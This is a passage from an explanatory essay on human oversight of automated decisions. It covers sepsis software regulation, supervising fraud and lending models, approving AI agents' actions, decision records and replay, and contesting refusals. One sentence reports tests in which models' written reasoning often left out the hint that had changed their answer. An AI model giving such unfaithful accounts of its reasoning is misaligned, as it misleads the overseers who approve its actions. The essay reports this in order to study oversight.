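Failing the fourth criterion does not ban the software. It means that the developer has to follow the rules for medical devices, which may include getting the agency's permission before selling it. In April 2024, the FDA (2024) authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 items from a patient's record to assign the patient to one of four categories of risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. The order lists over-reliance by users among the risks. The manufacturer must, among other things:

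- test the software on data from representative patients and report results for relevant subgroups
- show that the intended users can operate it safely and interpret its results in the setting where they will use it
- describe situations in which it may perform worse than expected
- monitor its performance after release and have procedures for informing users about it

The label must also warn users not to decide whether a patient has sepsis based on the output alone. The doctor still has to judge the patient, but much of the checking of the software happens before she sees an alarm. She can learn from that testing how often the software was right about earlier patients, but not whether somebody has mistyped this patient's temperature.

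Many sepsis tools have historically run as general decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). In 2026, Bayesian Health's Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System became the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis to get FDA clearance.

CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the system can flag sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. A 2022 study of over 764,000 patient encounters at five American hospitals reported that patients with sepsis had an 18 per cent lower risk of dying in hospital when clinicians acted on the alerts. Clinicians choose which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain some of the lower risk. Even so, a fast alert can probably be useful without a full review of its basis.

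### Watching the system instead of approving each output

With sepsis software, a clinician still makes the decision about each patient. A bank that must approve or block card payments within 50 milliseconds can't have a person decide each one, so it can only have a human "on the loop", who supervises the system as it runs.

The supervisor's job is to notice when the system as a whole has stopped working properly, which single errors rarely show. Suppose the lender replaces its underwriters with one manager watching a dashboard. The model normally refuses a quarter of applications, or 50 out of 200 in a morning, and that number typically varies by about six either way by chance. The manager would immediately notice if the model refused 100.

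She would probably not notice 55. But if 20 of the morning's applicants are self-employed, a fault that doubled their refusals from five to ten would produce that total. Counting self-employed applicants separately would make the fault much easier to spot, because their refusals normally vary by only about two by chance. However, someone has to think of that count before the fault occurs, and five more people will have been wrongly refused by the time the count triggers an alarm.

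When the alarm sounds, the manager needs to know what changed and when, which applicants it affects, what the system will do if she does nothing, and how long she has to decide. The reasons for one refusal are of little use at that point, but a few examples may help her find the cause later. If ten refused applicants all have a recorded income of zero, a broken data feed is a more likely cause than a sudden fall in earnings.

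Before an alarm, the supervisor also has to know what the normal range looks like, where the model is known to be weak and what the stop button does. If a bank's supervisor switches off the fraud model, the system might approve every payment, block every payment or fall back on simpler rules, and doing so at the wrong moment could do more harm than the original fault. She also needs the authority to stop the system, as Article 14 of the AI Act recognises, and practice in running the fallback. A manager who hasn't assessed a loan by hand for two years may not be able to take on 400 applications when the system stops.

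The sepsis order divides information in a similar way. Users can read about the software's known weaknesses in the label before they start, but they must rely on the manufacturer's monitoring to learn how it is currently performing.

This kind of supervision is not human review of individual decisions, so a customer who asks who considered her blocked payment would have to be told that nobody did.

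### Alternatives to nominal review

An organisation may be tempted to have a reviewer approve every output even when the reviewer has no time to check any of them. This nominal review costs money and catches few errors. It also makes an automated decision look like a human one, which can mislead the person affected about their rights, even if a court would later treat the decision as automated.

One alternative is to hold the action until someone can check it, as European passenger information units do with matches in airline bookings. The officer checking a match has some time if it comes up a day or two before departure, but much less once boarding has closed.

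Holding decisions for human review only works if the reviewers can keep up. If a bank holds 600 suspicious payments an hour and each takes three minutes to check, it needs 30 analysts. With only 20, the backlog grows by 200 payments an hour, and after eight hours a newly held payment waits four hours to be checked. In a hospital, a delay like that could be fatal for a patient with sepsis.

The organisation could instead let the software take only actions that someone can reverse. The bank's system might delay a payment but leave the decision to close an account to staff. But a fraudster would then keep his account for longer, and reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm. If the bank stops a rent payment on Friday and releases it on Monday, the tenant may still owe a late fee. The EU's Platform Work Directive bars platforms from automating even a suspension. A platform can lift a courier's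 suspension, but she may have lost a week's income by then.

Sending fewer cases to review gives reviewers more time for each. The online retailer in the two fraud experiments left only 15 per cent of transactions to its analysts, who took about 51 seconds per case in the second experiment when they saw the model's score. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 transactions would take about 142 hours, while reviewing only the 1,500 uncertain ones takes about 21. However, the system rejects another 3 per cent, or 300 buyers, without an analyst's review, and some of them will be honest customers whose purchases the model wrongly classified as fraud with high confidence.

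When a system follows fixed rules, people can do most of the checking once, before it goes into use. The FDA doesn't regulate software as a device if it warns doctors about known drug interactions and also meets the fourth criterion. Such a warning can come straight from the drug's approved labelling, which the doctor can look up. The lender could use a small decision tree in the same way.

Fixed rules may be less accurate, although on Psychoula and colleagues' card-fraud data a single decision tree did only slightly worse than a more complex model. They also miss new kinds of fraud until somebody rewrites the rules. A rule that everyone understands can still be wrong about individuals. The EU's passenger screening, for example, uses preset criteria and still produces many false matches.

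The remaining option is to automate openly and have staff review complaints instead. The organisation tells people that software made the decision, gives them the reasons immediately (as online platforms in the EU must when they restrict a post), and offers a prompt review by someone with time to do it properly. Wrong decisions harm people before anyone reviews them, and the organisation relies on those people to object. If 60 of the retailer's 300 rejected buyers were honest and one in ten complained, staff would correct six mistakes and never hear about the other 54. They could find more by reviewing a random sample of rejections.

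The best choice depends mainly on how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone can repair a mistake. A loan can usually wait a day, so the lender has little excuse for nominal review and should hold applications or hire another underwriter. A card payment can't wait, but the customer can usually try again, so openly automating the decision is reasonable if there is a good complaints process. A sepsis alarm can't wait either, and a complaint can't reverse a patient's death, so the case for testing the software thoroughly before anyone uses it is strongest here.

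### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, changing records and sending messages. If its operator requires a person to approve each action before the agent takes it, one task may need dozens of reviews.

The FDA considers software that acts in this way in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is open for comment until 19 October and proposes no change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the paper's scale of independence, which runs from providing information, through directing someone to act, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. A second scale measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate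 Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which adds that the FDA treats continuous supervision by a clinician differently from full autonomy. That distinction is useful only if the clinician has time to supervise, and the same difficulty arises under the fourth criterion.

Suppose the lender uses an agent to complete loan files, and the agent takes six actions per application, or 2,400 a day. If underwriters spend 15 seconds approving each action, approvals take 600 of the team's 1,800 minutes and leave three minutes per application for the credit decision. The lender could instead require approval only before the agent emails an applicant, which happens once per file and can't be undone. Approvals would then take 100 minutes, but nobody would review the agent's other actions, so the lender would need a way to restore any record the agent changes.

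Underwriters could also approve the agent's whole plan at the start. This takes one review instead of six, but the agent may find something in the third step that makes the rest of the plan unsuitable. It would have to stop and ask again before doing anything outside the approved plan.

A high approval rate does not show that the agent is reliable. If the underwriters approve 99 per cent of the 2,400 actions, they reject 24. If 48 of the actions are wrong, the underwriters have caught at most half of them, and may have caught none, since the 24 they rejected might all have been correct. The lender would learn more by having someone recheck a random sample of approved actions without time pressure, and by comparing approval rates early in a shift with rates several hours later.

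An explanation before execution can speed up each approval, but an agent's own explanation is weak evidence of why it chose an action. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models' written reasoning often omitted the hint that had changed their answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis found larger gains with explanations, but it covered human-AI work in general, not the approval of an agent's actions.

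The approver can more easily check what the action will do. Suppose the agent asks to correct "an apparent typing error" in a loan file. The underwriter can't tell from that phrase whether the correction is right. If ordinary software reads the pending command and displays "Change recorded debt from €14,000 to €1,400; previous value can be restored", she can check the bank statement to see which figure is correct.

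## Recording a decision so that it can be explained later

A decision record is the information an organisation stores about an individual decision when making it. An underwriter who approves an AI agent's change to a loan file sees the pending change for a few seconds. Unless the lender stores a copy of that screen, it can't later show what she approved. It also can't show the data, score and reasons behind an ordinary refusal unless it stores them.

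Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, work through what to record at every stage, from commissioning a system to investigating its decisions. For the moment of use, they recommend keeping the model's inputs and outputs, what users saw and how the screen presented it, times, versions, exceptional events and what the people involved did. For the refused loan applicant, the record might look like this:

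| Item | Entry for the refused applicant | What it later makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Debt €14,000, seven months in job, income | Checking them against the facts and running the model again |
| Source of each input | Debt from a credit agency, job dates from the application form | Tracing an error to whoever supplied the data |
| Model and code version | Scoring model 14, data preparation code 3.2 | Finding the right archived files |
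| Threshold | Refuse above 25 per cent | Showing why a risk of 31 per cent led to a refusal |
| Output | 31 per cent, recommend refusal | Testing whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Explanation shown | Debt +15, time in job +7, income −3 | Establishing what the underwriter knew |
| Reviewer's action and reasons | Named underwriter agreed: "debt too high, no guarantor" | Judging whether a person really considered the case |
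| Times | File opened 10:02:10, decision 10:05:40 | Putting events in order and measuring the review |

A lender can easily fail to record the inputs its model used. Before scoring, software converts the application into numbers, and it may fill a blank with an average or combine debt and income into a ratio. If the lender keeps only the application form, nobody can later find an error made in the conversion.

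The explanation belongs in the record because the lender may be unable to recreate it. KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random samples, and a language model may generate different reasons when run again.

Cobbe and colleagues stress that organisations must record what happens in practice, because it tends to differ from written procedure. The lender's manual may require underwriters to compare every debt with a bank statement, but that proves little if the log shows that this underwriter never opened one. The length of time a file was open is weaker evidence. A file open for three and a half minutes may have gone unread, although if it was open for only 12 seconds, it would be hard to argue that anyone reviewed it. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns companies that an organisational chart is not evidence of human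 oversight. It calls for companies to name the reviewer and document her authority to decide, the triggers for intervening and what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

Such records are useful even when nobody can explain the model. Cobbe and colleagues borrow their approach from English administrative law, under which courts mostly ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. The body must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can check much of this from the list of inputs, which would show that a model received an applicant's postcode or never received her guarantor's details.

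### Where the data came from and where it went

Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the full route data takes into and out of a decision, including which organisations handled it. If the credit agency discovers that it attached a stranger's loan to the applicant's file, the lender can use these provenance records to find every decision that used the wrong figure, including any made by a second system that reused her score. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds system configurations and workflow state to the details worth recording.

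Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture this information. With disclosed provenance, programmers program the loan software to log chosen events, so the log misses anything they didn't think of. With observed provenance, the operating system or platform logs the data flows between programs, even if their developers didn't plan for it. This leaves fewer gaps but produces a huge and complicated log. Neither method captures what the underwriter was thinking, so she has to type her reasons herself.

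Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything. Investigators may be unable to find what they need among too many records, and a leak would expose more people. Storage can also become a problem. At 200 kilobytes per application, the lender's 400 daily records take up only 80 megabytes a day, but a bank that stores 20 kilobytes for each of 10 million daily card payments needs 73 terabytes a year. Some material applies to thousands of decisions, such as how the lender chose its training data and which tests it ran. The lender can store this once per model version and put the version number in each decision record.

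### What a log established after a fatal crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Software was driving, and an operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline that investigators built from the car's log:

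| Seconds before impact | What the log contained |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown object; the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
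| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system starts a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The log showed that the sensors detected her in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to determine that she was crossing. The one-second delay in braking was deliberate. Uber told investigators that it had been worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. Investigators had to get this reason from the company because the log could show only when the delay happened.

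The operator said that she had been using the car's tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, but her phone was outside its view. Investigators learned from streaming companies' records that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

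Investigators couldn't answer every question from the records. Because of a slight communication delay, they couldn't tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel. The video was darker than the actual scene, so police returned to the road at night and found that an officer in the car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away. Uber said that managers spot-checked videos of operators, but it had kept records only when they found an infraction, so it couldn't document how often they checked. Similarly, a lender that records only the recommendations its underwriters overturn would struggle to prove that they had reviewed the others.

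The investigators also depended on Uber for the driving system's data. They compared it with data from the control modules Volvo had built into the car, and the overlapping measurements of the car's movement agreed. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who might be blamed has a reason to care what provenance records contain. A lender can protect its records from later tampering, for example with cryptography, but this can't show that the original entries were true. A credit agency's log of what it sent the lender would be a useful second source.

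After the crash, Uber simulated the same events with software from September 2018. The newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and would have braked in time to avoid her. The simulation result is evidence of whether the software changes worked, but it would be a false account of why the car hit her.

### Explaining an old refusal with today's model

The lender makes this mistake if it uses its current model to answer the complaint about the eleven-month-old refusal. These invented figures show what could happen:

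| | Original model, original data | Today's model, original data | Today's model, today's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant's risk | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Debt | +15 | +4 | +3 |
| Time in job | +7 | +16 | +6 |
| Income | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Her estimated risk | 31% | 30% | 19% |
| Recommendation | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

The explanation in the last column is obviously wrong, because it is for an approval that never happened. The one in the middle column is more dangerous. The score there is only one point from the original and the recommendation is the same, so a complaints officer could easily think the explanation was right. But it gives her short time in the job as the main reason for the refusal, when the main reason in the original decision was her debt.

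Suppose €5,000 of the recorded debt was a loan she had already repaid. If the lender tells her that debt was the main reason, she will probably check the figure and find the mistake. With her true debt of €9,000, the original model would have recommended approval. If the lender instead gives her time in the job as the main reason, she may check her employment dates, find them correct and drop a valid complaint. Even if she found the debt error, today's model would give her a risk of about 27 per cent on the corrected data, so the lender might tell her that the error had made no difference.

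### Running the old decision again

To avoid this, the lender can use replay, which means running the archived model on the archived inputs to reproduce the past output. It involves five steps, and each can fail:

1. **Retrieve the inputs.** Many databases keep only the latest value. If the applicant's debt has since fallen to €12,000 and the lender has overwritten the old figure, the original input is gone.
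2. **Load the model.** The lender may have deleted it when it introduced a new one, or the file may need a software library that no longer runs on current computers.
3. **Prepare the data with the original code.** Suppose the old code divided her debt by her gross income of €40,000, which gives 35 per cent, and the new code uses her take-home pay of €30,000. The same application now gives a ratio of 47 per cent.
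4. **Run the model and compare the output with the record.** For a decision tree the result should match. Some other models produce tiny differences between runs or between computers, which matter only when a score is very close to the limit.
5. **Compute the explanation again.** For a SHAP attribution, this takes the same version of the method, the same background rows and, if the method uses sampling, the same random seed.

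A matching score doesn't prove that the replay is correct, since a different model could also produce 31 per cent. The lender should also compare the version numbers and the stored attribution. If everything matches, the lender can use the replay to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time, such as what the model would have recommended with a debt of €9,000. Without a working replay, the lender can still provide the stored explanation but can't answer new questions about the model.

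Cobbe and colleagues note that records of the training process may allow some reconstruction if a model is lost. Reconstruction is a poor substitute for the original file because training often involves random choices, so the new model may differ from the original on the borderline cases that people complain about. Archiving the model usually takes little work by comparison. The lender could also replay a few old decisions every month to find missing files or broken libraries before a complaint depends on them.

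### Language models run by an outside provider

Replay is much harder if the recommendation came from a large language model on another company's servers. The lender doesn't have the model file, and the provider can withdraw or change the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may release a new version under the same model name without announcing it. OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a "system fingerprint" to help customers track changes. The lender can use the fingerprint to detect a change since the refusal, but it doesn't give the lender access to the old system.

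Even an unchanged model may give a different answer to the same request. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, and at higher temperatures it chooses partly at random. Fixing the random seed makes those random choices repeatable. Tests have found that outputs can still differ with temperature zero and a fixed seed, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) observes that people commonly assume these settings are enough to prevent it.

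The remaining differences begin with rounding. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Computers keep more digits than this, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

Rounding makes the results vary only if the order in which the computer adds the numbers changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports how researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained this change in 2025. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. The lender's result can therefore depend on how busy the server was. If "refuse" and "refer" are almost equally probable as the next word, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that word affects everything the model writes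 afterwards.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that keeps the order of calculations the same for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, but the baseline version reduced the amount of text processed per second by about 61.5 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) found that, with this approach, one request for a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch by 56 per cent. It proposes generating text normally, checking it and redoing any part that fails, so that the slowdown mainly affects requests that need repeatable answers. The paper suggests that the slowdown may be why deterministic inference is still mostly confined to debugging and verification.

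A lender that needs exact replay could run an open model on its own computers, archive the model and software, and accept slower processing. If it uses an outside provider, it has to rely much more on the original record: the full prompt, any documents the model retrieved, the settings, the fingerprint and the complete output. For an agent, the lender also needs to record the result of each search or command, because the same search may return something different a year later.

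The lender may not need to reproduce the model's answer exactly. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only when they involve properties relevant to the process. For a loan, the recommendation matters more than the wording. If the same model version is still available, the lender could run the old request 20 times. If 19 runs recommended refusal, the original answer was at least typical. If only 11 did, chance may have played a large part in the refusal, and the applicant would have good reason to want to know that. But even an exact replay reproduces only the text the model wrote, and the reasons stated in that text may not be what produced the recommendation.

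### Advice that stops being valid

Even an accurate explanation of the original refusal may be bad advice about the next application. "With debts of €9,000, the model would have recommended approval" remains true of the old model after retraining. But if the applicant treats it as a promise, she may spend a year paying off €5,000 and then be refused by the new model. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) takes its title from this kind of case.

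Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often advice for reversing a rejection fails after the model is replaced. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it rejected, and trained a second model of the same type on a later or corrected dataset. Then they checked how many of those people the second model would still reject if they followed the advice exactly.

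One pair of datasets contained bail decisions from 1978 and 1980. Another consisted of German credit data before and after researchers corrected errors in it. The "closest change" method looks for the smallest change that reverses the result, while "existing values" considers only values that already occur in the data. The table gives the share of advice that failed:

| Model | Bail, closest change | Bail, existing values | Credit, closest change | Credit, existing values |
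|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 96.6% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 0.05% | 36.8% | 35% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 19.3% | No advice found | No advice found |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A lender can't predict its own failure rate from these results. Logistic regression was at least 94 per cent accurate on both sets of bail data, yet nearly all its advice failed. Random forests did very well on bail and badly on credit. A third method, which uses a model of cause and effect, did not solve the problem either. On the credit data, 96 per cent of its advice failed for the random forest and none for logistic regression. The credit datasets had only 900 entries each and differed because of corrected errors rather than the passage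 of time, so the bail data is closer to ordinary retraining.

Rawal and colleagues also show why advice that asks for the smallest change is fragile. It leaves the person just inside the approval boundary, where a slight movement can exclude her again. In their simplest case, the model is linear and retraining shifts the boundary by a distance *δ* without tilting it. They assume that advice lands at varying distances beyond the old boundary, following an exponential distribution with an average distance of 1/*ρ*. The share that fails is then:

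$$1-e^{-\rho\delta}$$

If the advice puts people 2 points beyond the boundary on average and the boundary moves by 1 point, 39 per cent of the advice fails. With an average margin of 4 points, 22 per cent fails. The formula applies when the boundary moves against the applicants. If the boundary moves in their favour, all the advice in this simple case stays valid.

If each €1,000 of debt adds 2 points of risk, cutting the applicant's debts to €10,500 would bring her risk to 24 per cent, just under the limit. Cutting them to €9,000 would bring it to 21 per cent, which leaves a wider margin but requires her to repay another €1,500.

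Some researchers have tried a cleverer way to build in this margin, by searching for advice that survives small random changes to the model. *Towards Bridging the Gaps between the Right to Explanation* (2023) points out that one person's request to delete their data could still invalidate such advice for someone else, if the company updates its model in response. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, found that even robust advice can fail over time unless the world stays the same, which they consider unlikely. They propose a method that accounts for expected changes, but it needs a good estimate of how the world will change.

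The lender could take on some of the risk. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* suggests accounting for explanations already given when retraining the model. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also looks for a way to share the burden of keeping advice valid, using the fact that several models can perform about equally well. If two new models are equally accurate, but 95 per cent of earlier advice would remain valid under one and 70 per cent under the other, the lender has a good reason to choose the first.

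All this requires the lender to have stored its advice. It could then test each new model against that advice before using it, and either honour the old terms for a stated period or warn the people affected. At a minimum, it should tell applicants that the figure describes a past decision and that the model may change.

### How long to keep the record

The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months, but the applicant complained eleven months after the refusal. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. The lender built its own model and also uses it, so both articles would apply to it once these duties take effect for credit scoring in December 2027. If it deleted everything after six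 months, it would have nothing left to replay when the applicant complained.

Both articles treat financial institutions differently if EU financial services law regulates their internal governance. They must keep the logs as part of the documentation that this law requires. A bank therefore has to check that law for the retention period and can't assume that six months is enough.

The articles also cover only logs that the system generates automatically. A lender could keep every required log and still lose the underwriter's reasons, which may be in a separate program or an email.

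In the United States, Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep applications, the information used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, or 12 months for business credit. It doesn't expressly require lenders to keep the scoring model. An applicant can generally sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years after a violation, but the lender may have discarded a consumer file nearly three years before that deadline.

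| Rule | Minimum period | Must the lender still have the record after 11 months? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it | Not necessarily |
| The same articles, for regulated financial institutions | Set by the financial services rules on documentation | Depends on those rules |
| Regulation B, consumer credit | 25 months from notice of the decision | Yes, but not necessarily the model |
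| Regulation B, business credit | 12 months from notice of the decision | Yes, but not necessarily the model |

A lender can't keep every decision record forever, because the GDPR allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as they need it for their purposes. Both AI Act articles also leave room for data protection law to require a different period. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data that an organisation needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The lender can therefore justify keeping a record while the applicant could still sue, but not keeping it for 30 years just in case it is useful.

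The lender can keep different parts of the record for different periods. It might delete the detailed log of the underwriter's clicks after a few months, since the log also amounts to surveillance of an employee. It might keep the inputs, explanation and reasons until the time for legal claims has passed. Singh and colleagues see similar scope for summarising and compressing provenance data. Once a complaint arrives, the lender should pause deletion of everything connected with it, because a dispute can last for years, as the Dun & Bradstreet case did.

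The model archive can raise the same problem. If the lender has to delete the data of someone whose record served as a background row for SHAP, it may no longer be able to reproduce the refused applicant's explanation exactly. The lender could avoid this by using artificial background rows that describe no real person. It would have to use them from the start, because swapping them in later would change the explanation.

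## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

With a complete decision record, the lender can tell the refused applicant how it reached its decision eleven months ago. She wants the decision reversed, so she has to show that something was wrong with it. Suppose the lender sends her this letter:

> We refused your application because our model estimated your risk of default at 31 per cent, above our limit of 25 per cent. The main reasons were your existing debts and the short time you have been in your current job. If your debts had been €9,000 instead of €14,000, the model would have recommended approval.

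Every sentence in the letter accurately describes the model that scored her. The second describes a feature attribution, and the third is a counterfactual. Whether the letter helps her depends on what went wrong.

### Five grounds for a challenge

| Ground | What might have happened | What would reveal it | Is it in the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | €5,000 of the debt was a loan she had repaid | The recorded value and source of each input | For debt, yes |
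| An unlawful or irrelevant factor | Her postcode raised her score | A full list of inputs and a test with another postcode | No |
| A model used on the wrong population | The lender trained it on people with long credit records, and hers is short | Documentation of the training data and of error rates by group | No |
| A misapplied rule | The limit is 35 per cent with a guarantor, and the underwriter missed hers | The lending rules and the underwriter's reasons | No |
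| Circumstances the model could not see | She changed jobs within the same group of companies after nine years | A list of what the model considered, and a chance to add to it | In part |

She can spot the wrong debt figure only because the lender chose a counterfactual about debt. "If you had been in your job for three years, the model would have recommended approval" might be just as true, but she would have learned nothing from it about the €14,000. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Alice Huang and Thomas Grote make this point with a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank would do better to show the applicant its data and ask whether the data are correct. This seems right, and it's easy to do, since a list of 40 inputs fits on one page.

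An unlawful factor is harder to find. A list of main reasons leaves out small contributions, but two points from a postcode can decide the case for an applicant whose risk of 26 per cent is just over the limit. The model may also use a postcode that closely tracks ethnicity without receiving ethnicity itself, in which case changing the ethnicity on the form won't affect the score. Detecting this requires comparing many applicants, which an applicant can't do from her own file.

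Neither an attribution nor a counterfactual would show her that the model was trained on few people like her, because the software computes both in the same way however common her kind of case was in the training data. For that she needs documentation such as a model card, a short document that describes how well a model performs and for whom. If the card shows that the model is wrong about 10 per cent of all applicants but 30 per cent of those with short credit records like hers, she has a good reason to ask for a second look, even though she still can't prove that the model was wrong about her.

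In the guarantor example, the error was in the underwriter's note, "debt too high, no guarantor", so no technique for explaining models could have found it. The model made no mistake, and her risk of 31 per cent was below the limit that should have applied.

Sometimes the model applies a sound general pattern to someone it doesn't fit. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient, Yaojun, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the hospital tells him that the model would not have rated him high-risk if he had a different diet, he can explain why the pattern doesn't apply to him, but only if he knows a fair amount of medicine. The loan applicant is in a better position, because she knows why she changed jobs. She just needs to learn that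 the model counted only the months in her current job.

### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

The applicant can learn from the letter how the lender reached its decision but not why she should accept it. The computer scientists Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer argued in 2021 that explanations and justifications differ in kind, and that explainability alone can't make algorithmic decisions legitimate. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) builds on their distinction. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable, such as the rule that supports it and the authority of the person who applied it.

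An explanation can be accurate even when what it explains has no justification. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. It may be true that he would trust her less if she had another star sign, but this explains his belief without giving anyone else a reason to share it.

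The lender's statement that a short time in the job added seven points to the applicant's risk is also only an explanation. To justify counting it, the lender would need evidence that people in new jobs default more often, and the law would have to allow the use of that evidence. The lender would also need a reason to apply the pattern to someone who had moved within the same group of companies. The applicant could accept that the seven-point figure is accurate and still dispute the evidence, the lawfulness of using it and its relevance to their case. A refusal can also be justified even if the letter explaining it is badly written.

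Huang and Grote reserve "justification" for the separate question of whether an organisation should use a model at all, which experts have to answer from the model's overall record. The developers and the organisation carry the burden of proof on that question, while a person contesting an individual decision has to find the error in it. She can accept that the model is right 95 per cent of the time and still argue that its decision about her is among the other 5 per cent.

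Henin and Le Métayer also built a tool, Algocate, that uses norms to produce evidence for and against a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, find the idea sound but the tool hard to use in practice, because someone must first write out all the decision norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the possible arguments. A lender could do this for its risk limits, but it could hardly rank in advance every circumstance an applicant might raise, and the ones it misses are often those that matter in a complaint.

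### The dispute over counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a way to give people useful explanations without disclosing the model. In their view, an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and none of these requires knowing the model's internal logic. That logic may involve millions of variables that a layperson couldn't follow, and companies want to keep it secret. Wachter and colleagues would give counterfactuals to everyone, whether the decision was favourable or not and whether or not a human took part.

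Their form of counterfactual also states the values that led to the original score. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000 and would have offered the loan at £45,000. An applicant who earns £50,000 would see that the bank had the wrong figure. Only the recorded income helps her contest the refusal, and the bank could give her that without a counterfactual.

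Huang and Grote agree that the right counterfactual can be grounds for demanding that an organisation revoke a decision. Their example is Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. If a better test result would have got him an interview, he has the beginnings of a discrimination claim. He must still show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little to do with his ability to do the job.

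Many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. Behm might also have got an interview with more work experience, and an employer could truthfully tell him only that. People who suspect discrimination need to know what would have happened if they had been younger, or white, or a man, but software that looks for changes within a person's control may leave these counterfactuals out. One counterfactual will therefore rarely help someone both contest a decision and improve their next application. Retraining the model may also invalidate advice about the next application.

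Testing forbidden characteristics quickly becomes laborious because they have to be tested in combination. A model might give a Black woman the same result if she were white, or if she were a man, but a different one if she were a white man. With one alternative for each characteristic, there are seven combinations to test for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Freiesleben and colleagues make a more general objection, which concerns explanations that conflict with common sense. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved an applicant's chances. She can reasonably conclude that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but it may be wrong only about larger loans and correct about the amount she requested. The researchers find the same limitation in counterfactuals, LIME and a third method, Anchors, even when people combine them with sound intuitions.

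They name three kinds of evidence that, by an organisation's own standards, should lead it to reverse a decision. Two of them, incorrect data and neglected evidence that would have overruled the prediction, match grounds in the table. The third is predictive multiplicity, where other equally well-supported models give a different answer. If the lender had trained ten equally accurate models and six of them would have approved the applicant, her refusal depended largely on which model the lender happened to choose.

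I think this third ground for reversal is weaker. The disagreement shows that the evidence about her is ambiguous, not that she would repay. A lender that approved everyone its models disagreed about would accept more risk than it had decided to take. She also can't find out about the other models unless the lender tells her.

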